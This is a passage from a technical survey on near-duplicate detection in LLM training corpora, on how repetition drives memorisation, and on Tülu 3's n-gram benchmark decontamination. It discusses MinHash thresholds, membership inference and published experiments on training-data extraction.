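More values per band make the test stricter, and more bands make it more lenient. The probability of flagging a pair rises most steeply near J = (1/b)^(1/r), which is about 0.79 for *Nemotron-CC-Math*. *Nemotron-CC-Math* accordingly describes its target as 0.8, but a pair at exactly 0.8 still has about a one in three chance of being missed.

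Candidate pairs still need checking because a lenient setting lets in many that are not very similar. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company calculated the exact J for each candidate and accepted only those above its threshold. This removes the false candidates but cannot recover pairs that LSH missed. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* skips the exact calculation and relies on the estimate from 112 hash functions, which has a standard error of about 0.04 at J = 0.8.

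Finally, the program groups the matching records into clusters and keeps one from each. In *SomaliWeb v1*, 196,575 documents fell into 82,679 clusters, so keeping one from each removed 113,896 documents, about a tenth of the corpus. If A matches B and B matches C, many programs put all three in one cluster, even if A and C are less similar than the threshold requires. This chaining probably does little harm on web pages, but it could merge many different problems in a dataset with thousands of exercises written to one pattern.

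### Why short prompts escape

In a long document, one changed word hardly affects J. In a short one it can affect most of the shingles. If a text has N different shingles of w words each, and someone replaces one word well away from either end, then

J = (N − w) / (N + w).

A page of 1,000 words has 998 three-word shingles, so changing one word only lowers J to 0.994. The Texas question has eight shingles, and the same change lowers J to 0.45. For J to stay at 0.8 or above after one word changes, a text needs at least 27 shingles, or 29 words, and many prompts are shorter than that.

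Character shingles tolerate word changes better, since two different words may share letters, but they are still not enough to match the Texas pair. The next table shows the results of five published settings on this pair. The character shingles include spaces and the question mark.

| Shingles | J for the Texas pair | Threshold | Setting from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 words | 0.45 | 0.80 | *SomaliWeb v1* |
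| 3 characters | 0.79 | 0.85 | Bhattacharjee and colleagues |
| 5 characters | 0.71 | 0.80 | *Mix, MinHash, and Match* |
| 7 characters | 0.64 | 0.95 (0.80 against evaluations) | Reflection AI |
| 24 characters | 0.23 | 0.80 | *Nemotron-CC-Math* |

All five would keep both questions. The builders of the three pretraining corpora chose settings for long documents, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but the other two are meant for post-training data. CuratorKIT, the library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, uses three-character shingles and a threshold of 0.85 by default, and even with those settings it misses a one-word change here. If the text also includes answers written by two different models, J will usually fall much further.

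Reflection AI's threshold of 0.95 is stricter still. With seven-character shingles, changing one character in the middle of a sample brings J below 0.95 if the sample is shorter than 279 characters. The company uses this threshold only to compare training samples with each other. When it compares a training sample with an evaluation sample, it lowers the threshold to 0.80 to catch more possible contamination. That makes sense because wrongly deleting a training sample does little harm, whereas missing a test question can distort a published score.

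Reflection AI also says the method can't be expected to find paraphrases, translations or short questions inside much longer documents. The last limitation follows from the definition of J. The baker's question from the first section has 21 three-word shingles. A 500-word worksheet that includes the question contains all 21, but J is only 21/498, or about 0.04.

### Guru: different problems with the same template

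Lowering the threshold can catch short near-duplicates, but it also deletes different problems that are worded alike. With three-word shingles, changing "sells" to "sold" in the baker's question gives J = 0.75. Changing 12 loaves to 15 also gives J = 0.75, even though it makes a different problem. Both edits change one word in the middle of the question and affect the same number of shingles, so no threshold can separate the copy from the new problem.

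Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran into this while building Guru, a set of about 92,000 problems for reinforcement learning. Its maths portion began as three public collections that were bound to overlap: OR1 (105,000 problems), DeepScaleR (40,300) and DAPO (17,000). The counts in the previous section imply, for example, that DeepScaleR and the Skywork version of OR1 share at least 3,361 Omni-MATH questions.

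In a preliminary analysis, Cheng and colleagues tried embedding distance, Jaccard similarity and n-gram overlap. All were prone to flagging distinct problems as duplicates, and n-gram matching could do so merely because two problems had the same opening or template. They therefore chose a much narrower rule and removed a question only if its whole text appeared inside a longer question. This eliminated 27.2% of the maths samples, or about 44,000, and 7.5% of the code samples, or about 2,400. (Guru's summary table has a larger reduction for code, 26.2%, because it also counts later filtering.)

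The rule catches duplicates that differ only by added text, which Jaccard similarity handles badly. If one collection has the bare question and another adds "Give your answer as an integer", the program removes the bare version because the other contains it, however long the added text is. Keeping the longer version also preserves the instruction about the answer, which matters when a program has to check the answer. The rule can mistakenly remove a different question, since "Find the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 3" is contained in the same question about 35, but such mistakes should be rare.

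Its main weakness is that it misses near-duplicates that differ anywhere in the middle. It would keep both Texas questions, as well as two copies of a problem that differ in the commands used to typeset a fraction. The true overlap among Guru's maths sources is therefore probably more than 27.2%.

Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, went the other way. They extracted 945,683 question-answer pairs from university textbooks and removed similar questions by word-level MinHash with a threshold of 0.6. This left 767,893, a reduction of 18.8%, but the effect varied a great deal by subject:

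| Subject | Pairs before | Pairs after | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 72,735 | 39,984 | 45.0% |
| Biology | 104,320 | 71,693 | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 560,162 | 472,740 | 15.6% |
| Physics | 59,094 | 50,323 | 14.8% |
| Computer science | 22,212 | 19,433 | 12.5% |
| Medicine | 125,215 | 111,930 | 10.6% |
| Economics | 1,945 | 1,790 | 8.0% |

Fan and colleagues had a good reason to use a loose threshold. They ran every textbook passage through two extraction prompts, one strict and one lenient, so the same exercise could easily come out twice in slightly different words. But a threshold of 0.6 would also treat the 12-loaf and 15-loaf questions as duplicates, whether the shingles are one word long or five. Some of the chemistry exercises that were removed may well have differed from others only in the compound or the quantity.

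Fan and colleagues merged two public datasets with their own. The same threshold removed 13.7% of Nemotron-Science but none of the 1.15 million questions in NaturalReasoning, whose makers had presumably deduplicated it already.

Embeddings do not obviously solve the template problem. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, rejected MinHash for much the same reason as Cheng and colleagues. Language models wrote its prompts, which often followed one sentence pattern but differed in important details. *Fine-T2I* instead removed prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is reasonable for descriptions of pictures, where "a red fox in snow" and "a steam train in snow" have clearly different meanings. But the 12-loaf and 15-loaf questions mean almost the same thing, so an embedding will usually place them very close together.

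Dataset builders also disagree about whether to keep variants of a template. Reflection AI wanted each of its terminal tasks, which a model solves at a computer's command line, to cover something different, so it used embeddings and detailed topic labels to filter out "near-duplicates or templated tasks". For Guru, Cheng and colleagues treated such variants as distinct problems. Their caution seems right for maths, because wrongly deleting a variant loses a problem with its own answer, while missing a duplicate only adds some repetition. It is less convincing if a corpus has thousands of variants of one easy exercise. Cheng and colleagues addressed that separately with a difficulty filter, which later removed 54% of the remaining maths problems.

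### OpenThoughts: training with and without duplicates

The number of records a method removes doesn't show whether the model benefits. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested for a benefit in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, while building OpenThoughts3, a corpus of 1.2 million examples, each a question with a long worked answer. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks: three in maths, three in programming and two in science.

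They compared no deduplication, exact deduplication and what they call fuzzy deduplication. The fuzzy version finds the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both questions in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the longer question. It doesn't use MinHash. On a scale of 0 to 100, the two Texas questions score 94. The 12-loaf and 15-loaf questions score 99, because only one of their 112 characters differs. A threshold low enough to remove the Texas copy would therefore also remove the new baker's problem.

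Guha and colleagues combined each method with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question, all written by the model DeepSeek-R1. The total stayed at 31,600 examples, so a dataset with 16 answers per question had only 1,975 questions. The table gives the average benchmark scores. For code, Guha and colleagues list seven of the nine combinations.

| Deduplication | Answers per question | Science data | Maths data | Code data |
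| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 35.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| None | 4 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 41.2 |
| None | 16 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact | 1 | 35.0 | 41.7 | not listed |
| Exact | 4 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Exact | 16 | 36.2 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| Fuzzy | 1 | 34.2 | 37.4 | not listed |
| Fuzzy | 4 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Fuzzy | 16 | 36.1 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

With science data, all nine averages are between 34.2 and 36.2, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Deduplication made the results slightly worse with one answer per question and slightly better with sixteen, which looks like noise. With code data, the six combinations that use several answers per question are within 0.7 points of each other. The only listed combination with a single answer scored lowest, at 39.8, so the number of answers may have mattered more than the duplicates.

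For maths, however, exact deduplication beat no deduplication by 3.4 points with one answer, 1.5 with four and 3.6 with sixteen. (The paper's main text names four answers as the best choice for maths, but one did best in its full results.) If removing repetition caused the gain, fuzzy deduplication should have helped too, but on average it did no better than leaving the duplicates in. Fuzzy deduplication may have also deleted useful variants, or the gain from exact deduplication may be partly luck.

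The separate scores are a reason for some caution about the overall result. With four answers per question, the model trained without deduplication scored higher on the maths benchmarks, at 64.6 compared with 62.6 for exact deduplication. Its overall score was lower because it scored only 3.3 on programming, compared with 12.0, and neither dataset was meant to teach programming. The standard errors for maths are also as high as 1.5 points.

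Other choices in the same project had larger effects. The best and worst sources of code questions were 17.2 points apart, and using the best two code sources instead of sixteen added about 5 points. A builder with limited time would gain more from comparing sources than from tuning a similarity threshold.

The experiment provides little evidence about duplicate records whose answers are also identical. DeepSeek-R1 wrote new answers for all the questions, so a question that occurred twice in the sources entered the training data with two different solutions. This is nearly the same as asking for two answers on purpose. A small sample can also have a much lower rate of duplication than the pool it came from. If every question in a pool of a million records occurs twice, and a builder draws 31,600 records at random, only about 3% of them will have their duplicate in the sample. The effect could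 be larger in a corpus that uses the whole pool.

Guha and colleagues settled on exact deduplication for maths and science and none for code, with 16 answers per question in all three domains. They chose 16 mainly because it let them make a larger corpus from the same questions.

### Repeating identical records on purpose

Several experiments from 2026 found that repeating whole records, answers included, can help. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on long worked solutions. Every run in the table below had 51,200 training steps with one example per step. Some runs used 51,200 different examples once each, and others went through a smaller set many times. The scores are averages over two years of AIME (a US maths competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

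| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high when trained on 1,600 examples 32 times as when trained on 51,200 examples once. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison was not biased against the larger dataset. Scores stopped improving at about the point where the models could predict nearly every token of the training answers. After that, the scores of both Qwen models fell.

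Part of the gain came from the model learning when to stop, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, and about 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already had, but they leave the cause as an open question. In a related experiment, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones.

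*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar result for the larger Qwen3-14B. With the number of training steps fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples clearly beat one pass over 20,000.

These results don't justify leaving accidental duplicates in a merged corpus. Training for several passes repeats every record equally often, whereas merging repeats only the records that more than one builder copied. Someone who wants repetition can deduplicate first and choose the number of passes. Both experiments also used long reasoning solutions, so the results may not hold for a corpus of short factual answers.

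The benefit may also be less durable than it looks. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained on repeated solutions with one trained on fresh solutions, with everything else fixed. Repetition seemed harmless when this training ended. But after further fine-tuning on something else, the model trained on repeated solutions could no longer solve many of the 221 held-out maths problems in the test, and harsher fine-tuning caused larger losses. The pattern did not hold for an artificial skill that the pretrained model lacked, where repetition mainly slowed learning and the model trained on fresh solutions later lost the most.

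### The same prompts in two stages of training

Examples can also repeat between training stages, because builders often use the same public datasets for supervised fine-tuning and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026) measured the effect of this overlap in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate maths statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They first fine-tuned the model on 20,000 pairs of statements and translations, then applied reinforcement learning on about 16,000 prompts, of which 0%, 30% or 100% had already appeared in the first stage.

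A translation counted as correct if it passed Lean's checks and an LLM judge gave it at least 0.7 out of 1 for faithfulness to the original. The table shows the percentage of problems translated correctly on the first attempt, for problems from the Chinese university entrance exam (Gaokao-Formal) and a North American university competition (PutnamBench).

| Training | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
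| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.0 | 14.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 0% overlap | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 30% overlap | 48.6 | 22.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 100% overlap | 40.6 | 14.7 |

Full overlap did no visible harm, but it removed the benefit of the second stage. Su and colleagues think the model had already learned what it could from those prompts. With 30% overlap, about 11,200 prompts were still new, and the model kept roughly three quarters of the gain on Gaokao-Formal and over 90% on PutnamBench. This fits the idea that repeated prompts mostly waste training time.

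The problem would not have shown up in the training reward. The run with 30% overlap earned the highest average reward, but the run with no overlap did better on both benchmarks. Deduplicating each stage separately misses this kind of repetition, so it is also worth matching the reinforcement-learning prompts against the fine-tuning corpus.

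## Repeated examples and memorisation

A model can train on the same text many times because training makes several passes (epochs) through the corpus or because the corpus contains copies. If a record appears k times in the corpus and training lasts E epochs, the model trains on that record kE times. Training for more epochs after removing duplicates may therefore cancel some of the effect of removing them.

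Repeating a text in the training data makes a model more likely to memorise it. Altered copies that exact matching misses have much the same effect.

### How researchers measure memorisation

The most direct test of memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a training text and see whether it produces the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a text s extractable with n tokens of context if some n-token passage p comes directly before s in the training data and the model, when prompted with p, produces s exactly under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the model is given "My phone number is" and has to produce the number. In their main experiments, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 English words. *Early Detection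 and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies the same test after each epoch of fine-tuning and reports the percentage of training samples that the model completes exactly.

A model can complete a text correctly without having memorised it. For example, almost any model can continue a list of consecutive numbers. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the texts.

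Membership inference is a more sensitive test. A researcher collects texts from the training data and similar texts from outside it, then tries to tell them apart using the probabilities the model gives to their tokens. The simplest score is the model's loss, which is usually lower on texts it has trained on. A better score divides this loss by the loss of another model, so that a text doesn't seem memorised just because it is easy to predict. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen outside text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

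A high AUC shows that training on the texts had a detectable effect on the model, but the model may still be unable to reproduce any of them.

### Two founding experiments on pretraining

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on three versions of C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. The versions were the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed using MinHash, and one with repeated passages of 50 tokens or more removed. C4's makers had already deleted repeated paragraphs by hash, yet one 61-word sentence still occurred 61,036 times.

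Lee and colleagues then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

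After one epoch, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14, while removing only 3% of the documents in one version and 7% of the tokens in the other. After the second epoch, both deduplicated models copied somewhat more, which is consistent with the kE rule, and the reduction from removing near-duplicate documents shrank to a factor of six. But the model trained on the original data copied less after the second epoch, so these smaller changes may be partly noise.

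Carlini and colleagues measured how memorisation depends on the number of copies, using the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, and their training set, the 825-gigabyte Pile. They grouped passages by how often each occurred in the Pile, from twice to about 900 times, and ran the prefix test on every group. The share that the models completed grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

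A tenfold increase in model size raised memorisation by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also revealed more memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose a sample that favoured repeated text. From a random sample, they estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

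Memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. In T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to recall than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Carlini and colleagues also ran the prefix test on the models Lee and colleagues had trained. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on the deduplicated version completed 1.2%, and the model trained on the original completed 3.6%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, deduplication didn't help. Carlini and colleagues suspect it had missed some of the copies.

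Both experiments concern pretraining, in which every token of a document contributes to the loss. Later work supports their main result. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorisation, calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated finding in this literature.

### Copies with some of the words changed

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether altered copies of a text strengthen a model's memory of the original. They planted texts of about 100 tokens in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. When they changed four tokens in each of nine copies, the AUC was still 0.87.

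For the final version of the study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), they used four other models and worked out what fraction of an exact copy each altered copy was worth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote 200 texts of exactly 100 tokens.
2. A coin toss decided whether to plant each text. Every planted text went into a public-domain book in ten versions, namely the original and nine copies in which a program had replaced some randomly chosen tokens with plausible alternatives.
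3. The researchers trained a pretrained model on the books for one epoch and measured how well membership inference could separate the planted originals from the texts left out.
4. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies, to find the number, ν, that gave the same AUC as the altered copies.

Because one of the ten versions is always the original, the value of each altered copy is

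ρ = (ν − 1) / 9.

An altered copy strengthens memory of the original as much as an exact copy does if ρ is 1, and not at all if ρ is 0. In one run with ten tokens changed, the ten versions together had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Tokens changed, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
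| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.8 applies to copies with about five tokens changed. The other models gave similar results, with ρ between 0.60 and 0.65 for ten changed tokens. The learning rate had a large effect on how much a model memorised overall but little effect on ρ.

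The copies' shared wording mattered much more than their meaning. With ten tokens changed, using random words instead of plausible ones lowered ρ only from 0.65 to 0.54, even though it turned parts of the text into nonsense. Shilov and colleagues also had three chat models paraphrase the texts. GPT-4o's paraphrases, which kept the most of the original wording, had a ρ of 0.34. Mistral's had a ρ of 0.21, and Llama 3's, which kept the least, had a ρ of 0.13.

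The prefix test showed the same pattern. Shilov and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 75 tokens of each planted text and scored the similarity of its continuation to the real ending from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.47 after training on ten exact copies, 0.30 when nine of the copies had ten tokens changed, and 0.19 with only one copy.

### What exact matching leaves behind

Suppose a corpus merges ten sources that all contain the same 100-token question. If the copies are identical, exact matching removes nine of them. In the experiment, the AUC was 0.96 with ten copies and 0.61 with one, so removing the duplicates is a large improvement.

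Now suppose nine of the sources have each changed five tokens. Exact matching keeps all ten versions, which together strengthen memory of the original about as much as 1 + 9 × 0.78 ≈ 8 exact copies. MinHash might keep them too. If the five changes are well apart and each token is a word, an altered copy's Jaccard similarity to the original is only about 0.73 with three-word shingles, below the usual threshold of 0.8.

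This calculation is only a rough guide for an instruction-tuning corpus, because the planted texts were continuous prose and many prompts are much shorter than 100 tokens. The 12-loaf and 15-loaf versions of the baker's question would probably strengthen the model's memory of their shared wording, but their totals differ.

Altered copies are common in pretraining data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, and searched the corpus for variants. They estimated that each passage had about 4,000 more copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Removing every copy that shared a run of 50 tokens with the passage would still leave about 2,500 variants within 20 edits. They chose passages with many exact copies, so a typical passage would have far fewer variants.

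Some correlational evidence suggests that partial copies also strengthen memorisation during fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examines which sequences Pythia-1.4B memorised from its fine-tuning data, and counts how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's last 50 tokens occur elsewhere in that data. Memorised sequences had much more of this overlap than other sequences the model had learned in a similar way.

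### Repeated prompts and repeated answers

In instruction tuning, it matters which part of the record repeats. Many developers calculate the loss only on the answer. If a corpus contains the prompt x with the answer y twice, training maximises 2 log π(y | x), and the ideal value of π(y | x) is 1. If the same prompt has two different answers, y₁ and y₂, the corresponding terms are

log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x).

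The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this sum is highest when each is 1/2. A model that fitted the data perfectly would give each answer half the time.

The model's prediction is uncertain only at the token where the two answers diverge. That token identifies the answer, so the model can then complete it with high confidence, and a prefix test that includes the start of the answer could still extract both. But the model trains on each answer only once per epoch, instead of twice on the same one. It still trains twice on anything the answers share. Two solutions to the baker's question may have completely different wording, but both end in 36, so the model is trained to produce that number as many times as it would be with an exact duplicate.

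Many questions appear in public datasets with answers from different models. Keeping all the answers should reduce memorisation of any particular wording, compared with repeating one answer, but it probably reduces memorisation of the final result much less.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured what happens when the whole pair repeats. Each record had an instruction to fill in a missing private detail, a text that broke off just before it, and the email address or phone number that completed the text as the answer. They mixed these records with 75,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned for three epochs. In one experiment, they varied the number of copies of the same 50 records in Gemma-2-2B's training data. They counted a record as extracted if the model produced the right address or number.

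| Copies | Passes over three epochs | Records extracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 150 | 98% |

Most of the increase came between one copy and ten, so removing even a few surplus copies can make a big difference. But the range where the increase occurs depends on the model, so no single number of copies is safe for every model. In a separate experiment, which used different records for each number of copies, 88% of the details could be extracted from Gemma-2-2B at ten copies and 64% from LLaMA-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B, which reached 62% at 50 copies.

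The models were small, and Noor and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An email address is also much shorter than a typical answer in an instruction-tuning corpus. The results may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning on long solutions.

The experiment also shows how much the two measures of memorisation can differ. Noor and colleagues tested whether membership scores predicted which planted details they could extract. The recent method they tested had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and the plain loss reached 0.69. In a separate test, the recent method separated planted records from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96 for several models.

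### Post-training data reproduced by open models

Noor and colleagues planted their own records, so their results don't show how much of its real instruction-tuning data a released model has memorised. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using OLMo 2, whose developers published the 939,000 records they used for supervised fine-tuning.

The attack relies on the chat template. Developers usually introduce its special markers after pretraining, so the model associates them with the later training data. Barbero and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model only the markers that open a user's turn, and it generated a question and an answer. They collected a million of these outputs and searched the fine-tuning corpus for the record most similar to each one. The attack requires control over the template, which companies don't normally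 give to users of closed models.

Barbero and colleagues compared 100,000 of the model's outputs with the corpus. When they compared them as strings, with a similarity threshold of 0.9, the results suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing. When they compared embeddings instead, with a threshold of 0.95, they found far more matches. They conservatively estimate that string matching misses at least nine tenths of the data the model can reproduce.

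One of their examples shows why. The model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training record has the same question, the same correct option and nearly the same working, but most of the wrong options have different numbers. Most people would say that the model had reproduced the record, but the string similarity was only 0.70. The embedding similarity was 0.99.

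Other matches are harder to judge. Barbero and colleagues define memorisation broadly enough to include the patterns and templates of the training data. A model that has learned how to write bakery problems could produce a 15-loaf question whose embedding is very close to that of the 12-loaf one, without remembering that record. The tenfold difference therefore depends partly on how memorisation is defined.

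Barbero and colleagues report that some records were much easier to extract than others. Frequent records, such as reasoning problems that occur in several versions, seemed more likely to be extracted. Records that resembled text from earlier training stages were also more likely to be extracted. The study didn't vary the number of copies, so it is weaker evidence for the effect of repetition than the experiment by Noor and colleagues.

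They also tested whether the outputs could replace the original corpus by filtering them and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of them. The model scored 78.5 on GSM8K, compared with 73.8 for one fine-tuned on the original corpus, but did worse on MATH (17.1 compared with 20.8) and on a test of following instructions (50.3 compared with 66.2). Anyone who trains a model on another model's outputs may therefore be training on part of the other model's corpus, including any benchmark questions in it.

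A model can memorise prompts even when training doesn't directly teach it to write them. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, could reproduce some of its training questions word for word. Many of the questions were more probable under this model than under the pretrained model it came from, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. They don't know why. Leaving prompts out of the loss in supervised fine-tuning may therefore not fully prevent a model from learning them.

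### Membership inference at different training stages

In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 to compare the traces left by different stages of training. Between pretraining and post-training, OLMo 2 had a middle stage on selected high-quality data. For each stage, Shi and colleagues matched training texts with unseen texts of similar wording and, where they could, similar date and quality. A classifier given only the words had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, so the two groups did not differ in any obvious way.

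Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods of membership inference, and even the best had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of the best, which compares the model's loss with how well the text compresses, averaged 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. They attribute the higher mid-training score to the type of data, because mid-training included GSM8K, and curated maths problems like these were much easier to detect than other texts. Repetition might be part of the reason, since GSM8K problems appear in many datasets, but a comparison of finished models can't separate its effect from that of other features of maths problems.

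An AUC of 0.68 is too low to settle whether a model was trained on a particular test question. A builder who has the corpus can check much more reliably by searching it.

### Reproducing a text and recalling an answer

None of these tests quite measures whether a model answers a question from memory instead of working it out, which is what matters for a benchmark. A model can reproduce a question without remembering its answer, for example if it saw the question on a web page with no solution. It can also remember an answer without being able to reproduce the text. After training on several solutions to the baker's question, a model might answer "36" immediately but fail to complete any of the solutions word for word. A test that requires a 50-token match also can't detect that a model has memorised only a single-letter answer.

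In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, paraphrases added little to a model's memory of the original wording. But a paraphrased test question has the same answer as the original, and the model may learn that answer from either version. A low ρ is therefore not evidence that paraphrased test questions are harmless.

Memorising training answers doesn't mean that a model lacks skill, either. The models that Kopiczko and colleagues trained on repeated solutions also got better at new problems. Memory and skill can be hard to separate. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced a training question about dividing one polynomial by another, worked through the long division and gave the correct answer. The training record contained the question and answer but no working, so the model may have solved the problem, or it may have memorised the result and generated working that led to it.

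Changing the numbers in a question can sometimes show whether a model calculated its answer or recalled it. If a model answers 36 to the 15-loaf version of the baker's question, it is probably recalling the answer to the 12-loaf original. If it correctly answers 45, it can do the calculation, but it might still have answered the original from memory.

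## Tülu 3: searching public datasets for benchmark questions

Li and colleagues searched for exact copies of test questions, so they missed any question with even one word changed. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, had published the results of a search that allowed for some differences in wording. Its researchers were building Tülu 3, a family of open chat models, and compared popular public instruction datasets with the benchmarks they planned to test the models on. One of the datasets, as it stood in 2024, overlapped with 70.7% of the problems in HumanEval.

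### A pool of 23 million prompts

The Tülu 3 team first surveyed public datasets and reviewed each candidate by hand. Many were compilations of other datasets, so the team had to trace where each part came from to check its licence. The team excluded ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them had not agreed to have them used in training. It also removed the part of UltraFeedback that came from ShareGPT.

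The pool had 23,327,961 prompts, and the team kept 939,344 of them for supervised fine-tuning. The pool's size is a little misleading because one dataset of maths problems, OpenMathInstruct 2, supplied 94% of it, and the team used only 50,000 of that dataset's prompts. The other sources together had about 1.36 million prompts. The table shows the largest parts of the final mix.

| Source | Prompts used for SFT | Content |
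| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 Persona (five sets) | 284,919 | New maths, programming and instruction-following prompts by GPT-4o |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | Programming tasks that a language model rewrote |
| WildChat | 100,000 | Real users' conversations with GPT-4 |
| Aya | 100,000 | Prompts in many languages |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | Older language-processing tasks |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | Maths problems |
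| All others | 192,855 | Safety, science, tables, general chat and more maths |

### The matching rule

The team compared only the prompts, including every user turn in longer conversations. Dataset builders often have a new model rewrite the answers in an old dataset, so comparing answers is an unreliable way to tell whether two records share a question.

The rule has three steps:

1. A token in a test item counts as matched with a training record if it lies in a run of eight consecutive tokens (an 8-gram) that also occurs in that record.
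2. A test item overlaps with a training record if more than 50% of the item's tokens match that same record.
3. A dataset is contaminated if its records overlap with more than 2% of the items in any benchmark.

For a test item t and a training record d, the quantity in the second step is the coverage,

c(t, d) = (tokens of t that match d) / (all tokens of t).

The matches must all come from one record. Otherwise, stock phrases from a dozen unrelated prompts in a large dataset could together cover an ordinary question.

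Coverage works much better than Jaccard similarity for long records. When the baker's question appears inside a 500-word worksheet, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.04. Coverage is 100%, because all of the question's tokens occur in the worksheet and the worksheet's other text doesn't affect the score.

Ai2 published the search scripts, which run on Elasticsearch, an open search engine. Local Research Group, a study group that set out to clean its own training data the same way, reproduces the documentation. One script stores each user turn as a separate document in an index. Another retrieves the training documents that share n-grams with each test item and scores the item by the single document that covers the most of it. The output is a table with a contamination score for every pair of dataset and benchmark.

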